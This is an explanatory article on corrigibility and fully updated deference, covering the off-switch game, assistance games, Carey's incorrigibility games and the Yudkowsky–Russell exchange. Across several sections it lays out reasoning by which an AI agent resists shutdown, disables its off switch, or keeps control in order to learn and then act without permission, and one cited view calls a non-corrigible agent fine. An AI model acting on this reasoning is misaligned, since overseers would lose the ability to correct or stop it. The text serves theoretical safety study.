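# Does learning during deployment erode corrigibility that rests on uncertainty about human preferences?

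## How uncertainty about preferences gives an agent a reason to accept correction

Corrigibility is an AI agent's readiness to let people correct it, change it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. Designers rarely specify a complicated agent's goal correctly on the first attempt, so they need to be able to repair the agent later, and a sufficiently capable agent could interfere. One family of proposals tries to remove its motive to interfere. The designers make the agent's only aim to satisfy human preferences, leave it uncertain what those preferences are, and have it treat a human's order as evidence about them. If someone then tries to switch it off, the agent has reason to think it was about to do harm.

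As such an agent learns what people want, it becomes more useful and less uncertain. Many AI systems keep taking in information about their users after release, so they might lose their reason for accepting correction. Whether this happens depends on exactly what that reason is.

### Why a fixed goal works against correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the fault. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. A later paper, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), defines a formal variant called "shutdown instructability".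 *Corrigibility Transformation*, also later, applies the word to goals, which are corrigible if they allow the changes that people request through designated channels.

An ordinary goal-directed agent has reason to fail the first requirement. Such an agent is usually modelled as an expected-utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of cups of coffee it delivers. If someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen, it delivers none, so disabling the switch scores higher than leaving it alone, even if the robot has no instinct for self-preservation. The robot also has reason to resist having its goal rewritten, because it will deliver less coffee if it cares about tea tomorrow. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent still has this reason if it learns that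 its programmers meant to give it a different goal, because it judges the change by the goal it has now. It may then also have a motive to hide the discrepancy.

Soares and colleagues analysed an agent with two utility functions, one that applies if nobody presses its shutdown button and another that applies if somebody does and gives a fixed reward for shutting down. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some value to keep the button unpressed, by deceit or by force. If it is too high, the agent will sacrifice value to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming the programmers on purpose. A reward that exactly balances the two cases makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no motive to fight the button but also none to keep it working. Proposals that rest on uncertainty aim to go further by giving the agent a positive reason to leave the human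 in charge.

### Assistance games

These proposals are usually set in an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced under the name in its title, often shortened to CIRL. A human and a robot act in the same world. At the start, a parameter θ, which represents what the human wants, is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step both act, the world changes, and both receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot never acquires wants of its own. For example, it can learn that a person likes coffee by watching their mornings, without coming to like coffee itself.

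*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) illustrates the effect of a shared reward with an example in which Harriet, a human, and Robbie, a robot, make paperclips and staples. Harriet's values for one paperclip and one staple add up to a dollar. She makes two items, and then Robbie makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. In the solution, Harriet makes two staples if she values a paperclip at less than 44.6 cents, two paperclips if she values it at more than 55.4 cents, and one of each in between. Robbie then follows her lead with his larger batch. Suppose she values a paperclip at 45 cents and a staple at 55. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10. With Robbie watching, she makes one of each, worth $1.00, because he will then make 50 of each, worth $50.00 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth $49.50. She gives up ten cents on her own items to gain fifty cents on his. Her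 teaching doesn't have to be programmed in, because it follows from the two of them sharing a reward that only she knows.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state of the world and its belief about θ. What it has seen the human do matters only through that belief, so for this kind of agent, learning what people want means changing a probability distribution over θ.

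The agent updates its beliefs about the human's preferences by Bayes's rule. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate θ. When the human acts, the agent multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the action would be under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next observation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with toy blocks and two possible target shapes. For the first shape, the only sensible move is to put the next block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good, so a robot that assumes the builder is competent expects the side only half the time. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the first shape. If the robot gave that shape a probability of one quarter, it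 now raises it to two fifths and still considers the second shape more likely. How much the agent learns from an action depends on both its prior and its model of the person acting.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the assistance game to a single decision about shutdown. The robot has an action in mind, and the action would bring the human some value U, possibly negative, which the robot does not know. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which counts as zero. Or it can defer: it proposes the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. These are the payoffs, which human and robot share:

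| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |

The incentive to defer, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best thing the robot could do on its own:

Δ = E[waiting] − max{E[U], 0}

Now suppose that the human is rational, in the sense that she knows U and lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is not negative. Waiting then yields U whenever U is positive and zero otherwise. Compared with acting at once, it saves the robot all the cases in which the action would have done harm. Compared with switching itself off, it gains all the cases in which the action would have done good. The robot's best solo move is whichever leaves less room for improvement, so Δ is the smaller of the two amounts:

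Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

Neither amount can be negative, so Δ cannot be negative either. This gives the first half of the theorem, that deferring is never worse than acting alone. The second half covers a robot that gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Both amounts are then positive, so deferring is strictly better than anything the robot could do alone. This holds even if the robot is highly confident, as long as some doubt remains. Δ is zero only when the robot places all its belief about the action's value on one side of zero, and deferring then ties with the best solo move.

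The result depends on how the human chooses. If a random process, such as lightning, determined whether the robot was shut down regardless of the action's value U, and the robot could go ahead with probability p, waiting would be worth p · E[U]. That is never more than the larger of E[U] and zero. The robot has reason to welcome shutdown only insofar as shutdowns are more likely when the action is bad. For the same reason, human mistakes make deferring less valuable.

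The human may also know facts about the world that the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of her utility function could lack such a fact and do something she knows to be disastrous. The off switch would be useful in that case too, although the formal game combines all of the robot's uncertainty into one unknown number.

Russell gives a numerical example of the game in which Robbie, now Harriet's personal assistant, could book her into an expensive hotel. He thinks the net value to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average and dropping the plan is worth 0, so without a third option he would book. If he asks first, there is a 40 per cent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she agrees, in which case the value lies between 0 and 60 and averages 30.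 Asking is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking at once, so Δ is 8. The formula above also gives 8, because asking has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding an average loss of 20.

If the range is instead −60 to 40, Robbie would drop the plan when deciding alone. Asking is then worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, so Δ is again 8, but the gain now comes from plans he would have wrongly abandoned. In this model, deference therefore corrects an agent that is too cautious as well as one that is too reckless.

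Russell also accounts for the value of Harriet's time. In the first version of the example, Robbie should not ask if interrupting her would lose more than 8 in value. That threshold is much lower if Robbie is surer that she wants the booking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) moves the range to between −10 and 90, where booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so Robbie should not ask if the interruption would lose more than 0.5.

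### Good's theorem and its conditions

The gain from asking is an instance of a more general result about information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Suppose an agent can choose an action now, or can first learn which one of several mutually exclusive possibilities E is true and choose afterwards. Good's theorem compares the expected values:

Σ P(E) · max E[action | E] ≥ max E[action]

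On the right, the agent picks one action for all cases. On the left, it picks the best action for each finding, and the sum weights the results by each finding's probability. The left side cannot be smaller, because the agent could always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway. It is larger only if some finding would lead the agent to a better choice. In the hotel example, the findings are Harriet's yes and her no, and an agent that would book after either answer would gain nothing by hearing it. The best action after a yes is to book, worth 30, and the best action after a no is to do nothing, worth 0. The weighted average is the 18 that Robbie expected from asking.

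As Neth stresses, the theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule, and can learn without changing its options or the preferences at stake. Each of these conditions can fail. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine would at best approximate it. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead it. Robbie's proposal might change what Harriet wants. Deferring also requires the agent to act on the answer it receives, not just learn from it. If a bad connection sometimes turns Harriet's yes into a no, the agent will drop some plans she wanted, so an agent that is already fairly sure she would like a plan may do better by going ahead without asking.

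These objections narrow the result, but the central mechanism still seems sound: an agent that cares about a person's preferences, and knows less about them than she does, has something to gain from letting her veto its actions.

### Learning after release

The term "deployment" is confusing in this literature because sources differ on whether the machine is still learning about preferences at that stage. In one version of the original assistance game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split play into a learning phase, in which human and robot take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. The robot gets no more evidence about the reward during deployment, so its belief doesn't change. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes something closer to the opposite, with information about preferences flowing from people to machines at "run-time",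 while the machine is at work.

In current AI systems, that flow can take three routes: weight updates, stored memory and context. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any input, and a developer can keep adjusting them with data from use. These changes persist across conversations, and it is hard to tell from the numbers what the model has learned. Stored memory leaves the weights unchanged. The system saves notes, such as that a customer dislikes expensive hotels, and retrieves them in later sessions. A person with access can read, edit or delete these notes. Context is the material the model has available during the current task, namely the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its searches. It affects what the model does next, but has no further effect once it is gone unless some of it is saved to memory or used as training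 data.

An assistance game treats the robot's belief as a single object, whether it is stored in the weights or in a memory file. In a real system, where the belief is stored makes a considerable difference to anyone who has to correct it. A person can delete an overconfident note from a memory file even if the agent would have ignored her objections, but removing overconfidence from the weights may require retraining the model or restoring an earlier copy.

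Deployment learning could erode corrigibility in two senses, and either can happen without the other. In the first, the agent's incentive to defer, Δ, shrinks. Δ depends on the agent's beliefs and the model of the human behind them. In the second, the agent's behaviour towards correction gets worse, in that it stops asking when it should still ask, ignores an order, or works to keep people from giving one.

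An agent's behaviour can stay the same even as Δ, its expected gain from deferring to Harriet, falls almost to zero. If Harriet is rational, Δ is never negative, so an agent that always proposes an action and waits for her response loses nothing by it. An agent that stops asking may also do no harm, if Harriet would have said yes every time. The danger is that when Δ is very small, even minor drawbacks to deferring can outweigh it, such as an interruption or the suspicion that she will press the switch by mistake. Critics focus on the endpoint, where the agent has learned all it can and has no further reason to defer. They call this the problem of fully updated deference.

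An agent can also become less willing to accept correction while it is still uncertain. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn about U from those sources, and then decide for itself. An agent that learns during deployment is likely to have such sources. Soares and colleagues had raised a related difficulty a year earlier. They described an agent that is instructed to maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not know how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist attempts to switch it off and stop it drugging people, because it was never uncertain whether satisfaction was the right thing to maximise.

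## The case that learning removes the reason to defer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, argues that uncertainty about preferences gives an agent a reason to learn what people know, but not a reason to leave them in charge. If it can learn this and keep control, it will do both. The fullest statement of the argument is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, much of which Yudkowsky wrote.

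The argument starts from an agent whose goal depends on facts it does not yet know. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent's uncertainty about the value of cake is uncertainty about a historical fact it can investigate, so it has a reason to study political history. Yudkowsky calls the rule that maps facts to values a meta-utility function. In an assistance game, the relevant facts concern people, so the agent has a reason to study them.

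### Three possible goals

Suppose an agent believes that one of three utility functions, A, B or C, is correct, and gives each a probability of one third. No outcome is close to optimal under all three. The agent also believes that people know which function is correct, at least in the sense that what they would do without the agent would score fairly well under it. The agent begins to favour A and acts accordingly, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. They would be unlikely to do that if A were correct, so the agent drops A and divides its belief equally between B and C.

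The agent could now ignore the evidence and carry on with A, gamble on B or C, look for a compromise that does tolerably under both, or shut down and let people pursue what they actually want. In the illustrative numbers here, 1 is a perfect result by the correct function. A gamble is worth 0.9 if it is right and −0.3 if it is wrong, because pursuing the wrong goal does harm. Its average is 0.3. The best compromise is worth 0.4. People acting after a shutdown achieve 0.6, because they are less capable than the agent but pursue the right goal. The agent therefore prefers to shut down.

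In general, it prefers shutdown to compromise when

½ B(compromise) + ½ C(compromise) < ½ B(what people do if B is correct) + ½ C(what people do if C is correct)

People can satisfy this condition even if they are much worse than the agent at getting results, but not if a good compromise between the candidates exists. If B is the number of paperclips and C is the number of staples, a universe filled half with each probably scores higher on both than anything people would do. But a realistic agent would have far more than two candidates left, and the more they differ, the worse any single compromise becomes.

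The example supports assistance games until Yudkowsky adds another option. The agent could avoid being shut down, keep observing people until it knows whether B or C is correct, and then pursue that function itself. In the example this is worth 0.9, more than either the compromise or the shutdown. People's only advantage was that they knew which function was correct, and the agent now expects to know this too.

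The size of that advantage depends on how well the agent expects to learn. If it will eventually choose correctly with probability q, the plan is worth 0.9q − 0.3(1 − q), which exceeds 0.6 only when q is above three quarters. An agent that expects to remain too uncertain to reach that threshold should still shut down.

The 0.6 is also open to question. People who switch off a faulty agent usually mean to repair it and turn it on again, so the alternative to the faulty agent is people working with a better one. If the repaired version would pursue the same goal just as competently, the agent loses little except time by shutting down. It has a strong reason to resist only if it expects the repaired version to pursue a goal that scores worse by the standard the agent itself would arrive at.

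### Learning without giving up control

Good's theorem, which gave the agent a reason to ask Harriet, also supports the plan to keep observing, because it concerns an agent that learns and then chooses freely. An agent that defers has to obey the answer, and Neth shows that this can be worth less than learning and choosing freely. In the hotel example, Robbie is 90 per cent sure that Harriet wants the booking, and booking at once is worth 40. If her answer has a 2 per cent chance of being misleading, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Robbie would book whatever she said. An agent can therefore value a person's opinion as evidence and still have no reason to let her overrule it.

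Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot might take essentially the extra option Yudkowsky describes if it had sources of information other than the human's decision. In Russell's original hotel example, asking was worth 18. Suppose Robbie could instead learn exactly what the booking is worth to Harriet by reading her diary. He would book in the same 60 per cent of cases, so the diary is also worth 18. He has no reason to prefer either if Harriet never makes a mistake, but if she gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, asking is worth only 16.7 and he prefers the diary.

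So if an outside source is perfect and takes no effort to use, the human's decision has no value of its own, and even a small chance of human error counts against deferring. In the three-function example, the agent has another reason to keep control, because people would carry out the right plan less well than it would. Real sources are imperfect and take effort to use. Robbie cannot learn from last spring's diary that Harriet changed her mind this morning, and asking her is usually the easiest way to find out.

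Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme case. If an agent's uncertainty about its goal depends on what its programmers are like, a sufficiently advanced agent would by default take them apart, learn everything about them at the molecular level, update on it and carry on. Such an agent would have to be able to learn almost anything about people except that they object to being taken apart. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks realistic uncertainty about human preferences is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone, because people so obviously oppose that. The extreme case seems to require a badly flawed rule for learning preferences as well as an agent keen to learn. The flawed rule isn't needed for the milder case, in which the agent reads the diary and stops asking.

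### Attempted repairs

Designers might try to prevent this learning by making the agent believe that observation cannot settle whether B or C is correct, but that would undermine its reason to shut down. The agent was willing to shut down only because it believed that people would do things suited to B if B were correct and things suited to C if C were. If that belief is true, the agent can learn which is correct by watching what people do.

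Designers could instead have the agent believe that people would behave the same way in either case. The agent would then learn nothing by watching them, but it would also have no reason to hand over control. Suppose that what people would do scores 0.6 under both functions. An agent at least as capable as they are could probably find an action that scores at least 0.6 under both. Its best compromise would then rise from 0.4 to at least 0.6, and letting people act would no longer score higher. A less capable agent could still prefer to let people act, but because of their skill rather than their knowledge of its goal.

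A different repair is to give the agent uncertainty that no possible observation can resolve. Arbital's answer is that the agent will average over it. Suppose, again for illustration, that it is stuck at even odds between B and C. One plan scores 10 under B and 0 under C, and another scores 4 under B and 8 under C. The averages are 5 and 6, so the agent picks the second plan, exactly as it would if it were certain that the plans were worth 5 and 6. After it has learned all it can, it behaves as if it had a single fixed goal:

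U = Σ P(i) · Uᵢ

Here P(i) is the probability it still gives to each candidate Uᵢ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also start from the fact that, in a Markov decision process (the standard model of sequential decisions), an agent that cannot learn more about its reward behaves the same if its designers replace the distribution of possible rewards with its average. Their proposal gives the agent a reason to value the off switch by treating a press of it as new information about the reward. Uncertainty that nothing can resolve therefore gives the agent no such reason.

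Yudkowsky makes a related point in an exchange with Russell, published in Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley.) Russell had said that an agent would keep acting cautiously and asking permission while it could still gain information. Yudkowsky replied that the agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would reduce its remaining doubt, which can happen well before it is certain. An agent that remains 70 per cent certain may act as decisively as one that is 100 per cent certain. The amount of uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will defer. The incentive to defer lasts only if the agent can best resolve some of its uncertainty by leaving the decision to people.

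The last repair tries to give the agent the designers' own reason for wanting a shutdown button, which is their suspicion that the agent would reach the wrong conclusion even after seeing all the evidence. Arbital describes an obstacle to this. If the agent treats programmers approaching the button as evidence of a flaw, it will update on that evidence and then trust its updated view. To share the designers' suspicion, it would need to believe that its conclusion would still be wrong after it had taken the warning into account.

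Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. You must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever city you choose. An agent that thought about its own goal in this way would expect every conclusion it reached to be mistaken, except the decision to shut down. But different decision theories handle the puzzle differently, and Arbital offers the comparison only as a possible line of research.

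### When the agent learns the wrong goal

In the three-function example, one of the candidates is correct, so an agent that resisted shutdown to find it might benefit people. Ivan Vendrov has defended assistance games partly for this reason. Yudkowsky's main worry is an agent that learns everything it can and still ends up with the wrong goal. Arbital uses V for what people really want and T for the goal the agent's learning rule would give it once it had all the evidence it could reasonably obtain. If T is close to V, people don't need the shutdown button, but otherwise the agent has the same reasons to resist correction as one that had T as a fixed goal from the start.

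An agent could know everything about people and still get their preferences wrong. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a short forum post, distinguishes learning about the world from turning that knowledge into a goal. Learning is the easy task, and even a badly misaligned agent would do it, if only to deceive people better. The hard task is turning the knowledge into a goal, which requires a rule that picks out human preferences from everything else the agent knows. The agent's designers have to supply that rule. Another species would need a different one to pick out its own preferences, though Bayes's rule would still work for learning about the world. The agent would also resist changes to the rule its designers gave it, because it would judge any change by the goal it expects the current rule to produce.

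To illustrate the problem, Alexander describes an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It thinks the colour is probably blue. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what their favourite colour is, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The agent really was unsure about the colour and learned the right answer, but it was never unsure about whether to make paperclips.

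Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed small games in which the harm from this kind of failure can be calculated exactly. In the simplest, the human has a preference parameter θ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends one of them. In one game out of ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the agent calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and whatever it believes about θ.

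The error does harm in the 5 per cent of games where the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The average loss from it is 2.5 per game, and no game can bring in more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does. Carey then let the human order the agent to shut down, but this did not help because the faulty agent still expected to gain by continuing. It was uncertain about θ and had the correct prior for it, but it had no doubt about the part of its reward function that was wrong. Carey chose the payoffs to illustrate this failure, so the games show that it is possible but not how often it would happen. He argues more broadly that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, including its programmers' mistakes, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

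Russell objected that the agent in Alexander's example is completely certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers gave zero probability to every goal other than filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule that anyone currently knows how to state would lead to a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct. Theorems about when a learner's beliefs converge on the truth are relevant to that question, but Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger than anything Carey's games establish.

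### Resisting now in order to learn later

If Yudkowsky is right, an agent can resist shutdown before it has finished learning. In the three-function example, the agent still considers B and C equally likely when it decides to avoid shutdown. It does so because it expects to learn later which is correct and to act on it. A system that keeps learning after release might therefore have a reason to resist correction on its first day, when it knows least about its users.

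Arbital supports this with three premises. The first is that a Bayesian agent cannot predict the direction in which its beliefs will change. If it knew that tomorrow's evidence would make it more confident of something, it should already be more confident. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will be at least roughly as good as people at any mental task, including predicting their own future preferences. The third is that their behaviour will look to people as if it came from coherent probabilities and utilities, because they will have dropped any strategy that people could see was inferior. So if the designers can foresee that the agent will end up wanting to run things without human interference, the agent can foresee it too, and will behave as if it had already reached that point. Arbital adds that the agent would not need to be superhuman to foresee this.

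The argument for early resistance seems to depend less on the premise about predictable changes of belief than Arbital suggests. The agent can predict that it will become confident, but not which function, B or C, it will become confident of. Until the evidence arrives, it should stay evenly split and not pursue either function as if it had already learned the answer. But it can predict that staying in control will be useful once it learns. The argument rests on how much better the agent expects to do by staying in control, 0.9 against 0.6 in the illustration, and not on a general rule that agents act now on beliefs they will hold later.

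The comparison also depends on three assumptions about the agent. First, it must care about results far enough ahead to benefit from later learning, so an agent whose task ends this afternoon has little to gain. Second, it must expect the evidence to remain available if it resists, although people are likely to behave differently when they are fighting an AI system than when they trust it. Third, it must expect resistance to succeed often enough. Suppose that a failed attempt leaves people with an outcome worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, because they lose time and are slower to trust the repaired version. If resistance succeeds with probability p, it is worth 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.6 only if p is above one quarter. A weak agent would usually do better to comply, but it would lose this reason to comply as it became more capable.

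The premise most open to dispute is about what the agent learns from the order to shut down. Russell replied to Yudkowsky that "do nothing, keep observing" is an action, so the agent should propose it and let the human decide, as with any other action in the off-switch game. Observing might use scarce resources or block the train tracks. If the agent isn't sure the human would allow it to observe, it learns from her decision. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with the agent continuing.

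But the plan in Yudkowsky's example is to keep observing and then act without permission, and people could have good reasons to forbid that even if the observing is harmless. We can apply the off-switch theorem to the whole plan, with W as the plan's value minus the value of shutting down. If the agent thinks W could be positive or negative, and that the human knows which, it should let her decide. In the example, W is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 whether B or C is correct. The agent is certain W is positive, so its incentive to defer on this choice is already zero, however uncertain it is about B and C. When people press the button anyway, it concludes A was wrong, but it cannot conclude that its plan is bad.

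An agent with a wider set of hypotheses would assign some probability to its own learning going wrong, and would raise that probability when people who understand its design try to stop it. This could be enough to make it shut down. Whether an agent that foresees its own learning will resist shutdown therefore depends largely on whether its designers gave it a way to represent its own failure, and on whether it thinks people would recognise that failure better than it would. The argument is strongest against agents like Carey's, which cannot represent their own error.

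### The task that uncertainty leaves to the designers

Christiano restates the problem without relying on the agent's motives at the moment of shutdown. Once an agent has updated on all the evidence, uncertainty about its utility function does not by itself make it corrigible, so its designers still have to write down a procedure for learning human values that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers expect this to be very hard, perhaps because any prior they write will be wrong or because the available data are not enough to determine what people value. They had hoped to avoid the task by making the agent corrigible, so that people could correct it if it learned the wrong thing. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that making the agent uncertain does not avoid the task.

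The restatement is compatible with real progress in value learning. When Alexander suggested that assistance games only move the problem up a level, from specifying preferences to specifying how to learn them, Russell compared the objection to dismissing an algorithm for square roots, even though writing a correct algorithm is far easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than a full description of them. But he argued that even an agent with a perfect rule would not let people shut it down, though nobody would need to, and that if the rule contained a mistake, people would be unable to fix it.

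Christiano allows that someone could still be optimistic about uncertainty if they thought the limit was far away, or that researchers would overcome the other difficulties of value learning. A distant limit would leave years to find mistakes while the agent still had something to learn from people. But if the argument from foreseen learning holds, distance alone offers little protection, because an agent that expects to reach the limit has a reason to guard its position long before then.

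## The case that deference fades only as it stops being needed

An agent that resists shutdown because it has learned what people want may be right to resist. In the example of three utility functions, staying in control was worth 0.9 and shutting down was worth 0.6. If those numbers measure what people want, a person who shuts the agent down gives up a third of the value she could have had, and she would leave it running if she could see the comparison. Defenders of assistance games accept that deference fades as the agent learns, but they deny that anyone loses by it, provided the agent has learned the right thing.

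Rohin Shah, who summarised *Human Compatible* for an alignment research newsletter in 2019, thinks an agent with nothing left to learn should already know that people like to be happy and dislike being killed. If it then maximises the average of its remaining candidate rewards, the results should be good. He also considers an agent that disables its off switch in order to keep observing. Such an agent might be confident only that doing nothing is safe, so it would do nothing and watch until it understood why the human had wanted to switch it off. Shah doesn't much like this outcome, but he doesn't consider it a catastrophe. He thinks the really bad outcomes require an agent that has become confident of the wrong reward. In the discussion of a forum post, *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, he describes an agent whose designers have somehow solved the approach's other problems.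 He calls this agent aligned but not corrigible, because it would prevent people from shutting it down, and he thinks that would be fine.

### Russell's two answers

Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet altogether, and answers "yes and yes". One of these answers is benign, and it applies when Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to Harriet's true values, such as 12 cents for a paperclip and 88 cents for a staple. Robbie then becomes more accurate as he becomes more certain. Eventually he does exactly what she would have done in his place, so she doesn't care whether he asks and never has a reason to switch him off.

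Robbie doesn't even have to learn the exact values. In the paperclip game, when Harriet makes one of each, he learns only that she values a paperclip between 44.6 and 55.4 cents. Fifty of each are worth $50.00 to her anywhere in that range, while 90 of either item are worth at most $49.86. Robbie is still uncertain, but the same action is best for every value he considers possible, so he gains nothing by asking and she gains nothing by stopping him. An agent can stop deferring before it is certain, as critics point out, but that does no harm in a case like this one.

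Learning can also erode deference in a less benign way. Suppose Robbie is certain from the start that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, when its true value to her is 12 cents. As he sees more evidence, he will move towards 25 cents, the closest value he considers possible, and become sure of it. He then stops asking permission even though his objective is wrong, much like a machine with a fixed goal. Russell doesn't consider this very serious for office supplies, but the same thing could happen to a machine weighing length of life against quality of life for a seriously ill patient.

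His remedy is never to rule out a logically possible preference. Robbie should allow for a Harriet who would pay to have staples taken away, perhaps because she once stapled her finger to a table. He should also be able to discover concerns that nobody listed for him. A Robbie who knows only about sea level, temperature and rainfall would turn the sky orange for a slight improvement in those. If the things he knows about can't explain Harriet's choices, he should infer that something is missing and look for it. Russell knew of no working machine that does this. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* likewise says that a robot that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people under certain assumptions about which preferences its prior allows and how biased that prior is.

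In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell suggested that the agent's prior could be slightly wrong, excluding Harriet's true utility function but including another that would give her at least 99.9 per cent of the value she could have had. She would probably still do far better than she could on her own. Alexander had argued that an agent whose goal is even 0.1 per cent off would resist correction just as one with a badly wrong goal would. Russell's claim is compatible with this, because it is about how much Harriet would lose if the agent resisted, not whether it would resist.

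Russell's 0.1 per cent is a difference in results, not in the description of what Harriet wants. A description could get 999 of her thousand concerns right and leave out only the colour of the sky, and the agent might then sacrifice the sky for a trivial gain on the others. So designers who have described her preferences almost completely can't assume that the results will be almost perfect.

### Vendrov's division of the problem

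Ivan Vendrov argues that fully updated deference is a problem about priors, not a separate one. In Yudkowsky's example, the agent divides its belief among three possible sets of human preferences, A, B and C. Vendrov reads the example as one where people's real preferences, V, are none of the three, so the agent gives the truth a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. He says that anyone who favours assistance games already agrees that the prior has to include V. Such a prior is easy to describe in the abstract; the Solomonoff prior, for instance, gives some probability to every function that a computer program could calculate. An agent that reasons with it may be intractably hard to build, but Vendrov treats that too as a problem about priors.

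Vendrov then supposes that V is one of the three functions and runs the example again. The agent still refuses to shut down, because it expects to do better than people would under whichever function turns out to be correct. If that belief is true, shutting down would be bad by people's own standards. If it is false, the agent has made a mistake, and he expects more capable agents to make fewer mistakes.

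Vendrov considers two reasons why a very capable agent could still hold false beliefs. The first is that its code might contain an error, but that threatens almost any approach to alignment. He takes the second, competition, more seriously. Developers tend to select systems for what they can accomplish, and a system that carefully tracks what it doesn't know may lose out to one that simply acts. He reads *Human Compatible* as a call to improve machines' reasoning about uncertainty faster than their ability to optimise, which could be a good strategy in theory but too expensive in practice.

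On this account, the problem of fully updated deference combines a wrong prior with the competitive disadvantage of keeping beliefs accurate. Vendrov doesn't claim that anyone has solved either part. He is unsure whether the uncertainty approach is conceptual progress, since it may replace a hard problem with an impossible one.

The division is useful because it identifies two things to work on, but the claim that capable agents make fewer mistakes seems hasty. Alexander wrote and rewrote his article a few times that day, frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard, and he asks whether this reveals a preference for writing and deleting articles. A more capable agent would predict his behaviour better, but if it used a bad rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, it could still conclude that he enjoys deleting drafts, even with V in its prior. Shah similarly argues that fully updated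 deference could be a problem if the agent's model of how people act is wrong, even if its prior is not.

### Keeping the model good enough

Christiano reports a discussion with Russell that suggests how designers could work with imperfect models. As Christiano understood him, Russell thinks that inferring people's goals from their behaviour may be hard in the limit, but that cognitive science may be able to keep up with AI. At each stage, researchers would write down the best prior they could, and people would be happy to have that stage's AI systems optimise the resulting best guess. Designers would only need a procedure good enough for their current machines, even if it would not give the right answer with infinite data.

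Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to serve as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. Vendrov also values it as a stopgap, because better value learning would let people safely deploy more capable systems and give them more time. He thinks it might even be decisive if combined with efforts to automate alignment research.

The plan requires people to be able to repeatedly replace one model of human preferences with a better one. An agent that treats new findings in psychology as evidence about Harriet would accept the better model. But an agent whose designers built in the old model as a fixed assumption might resist the change, as an agent with a fixed goal would. So even if the science keeps pace with AI, it protects people only if the agents already deployed can accept its results or are too weak to refuse them.

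### A guarantee for repeated games

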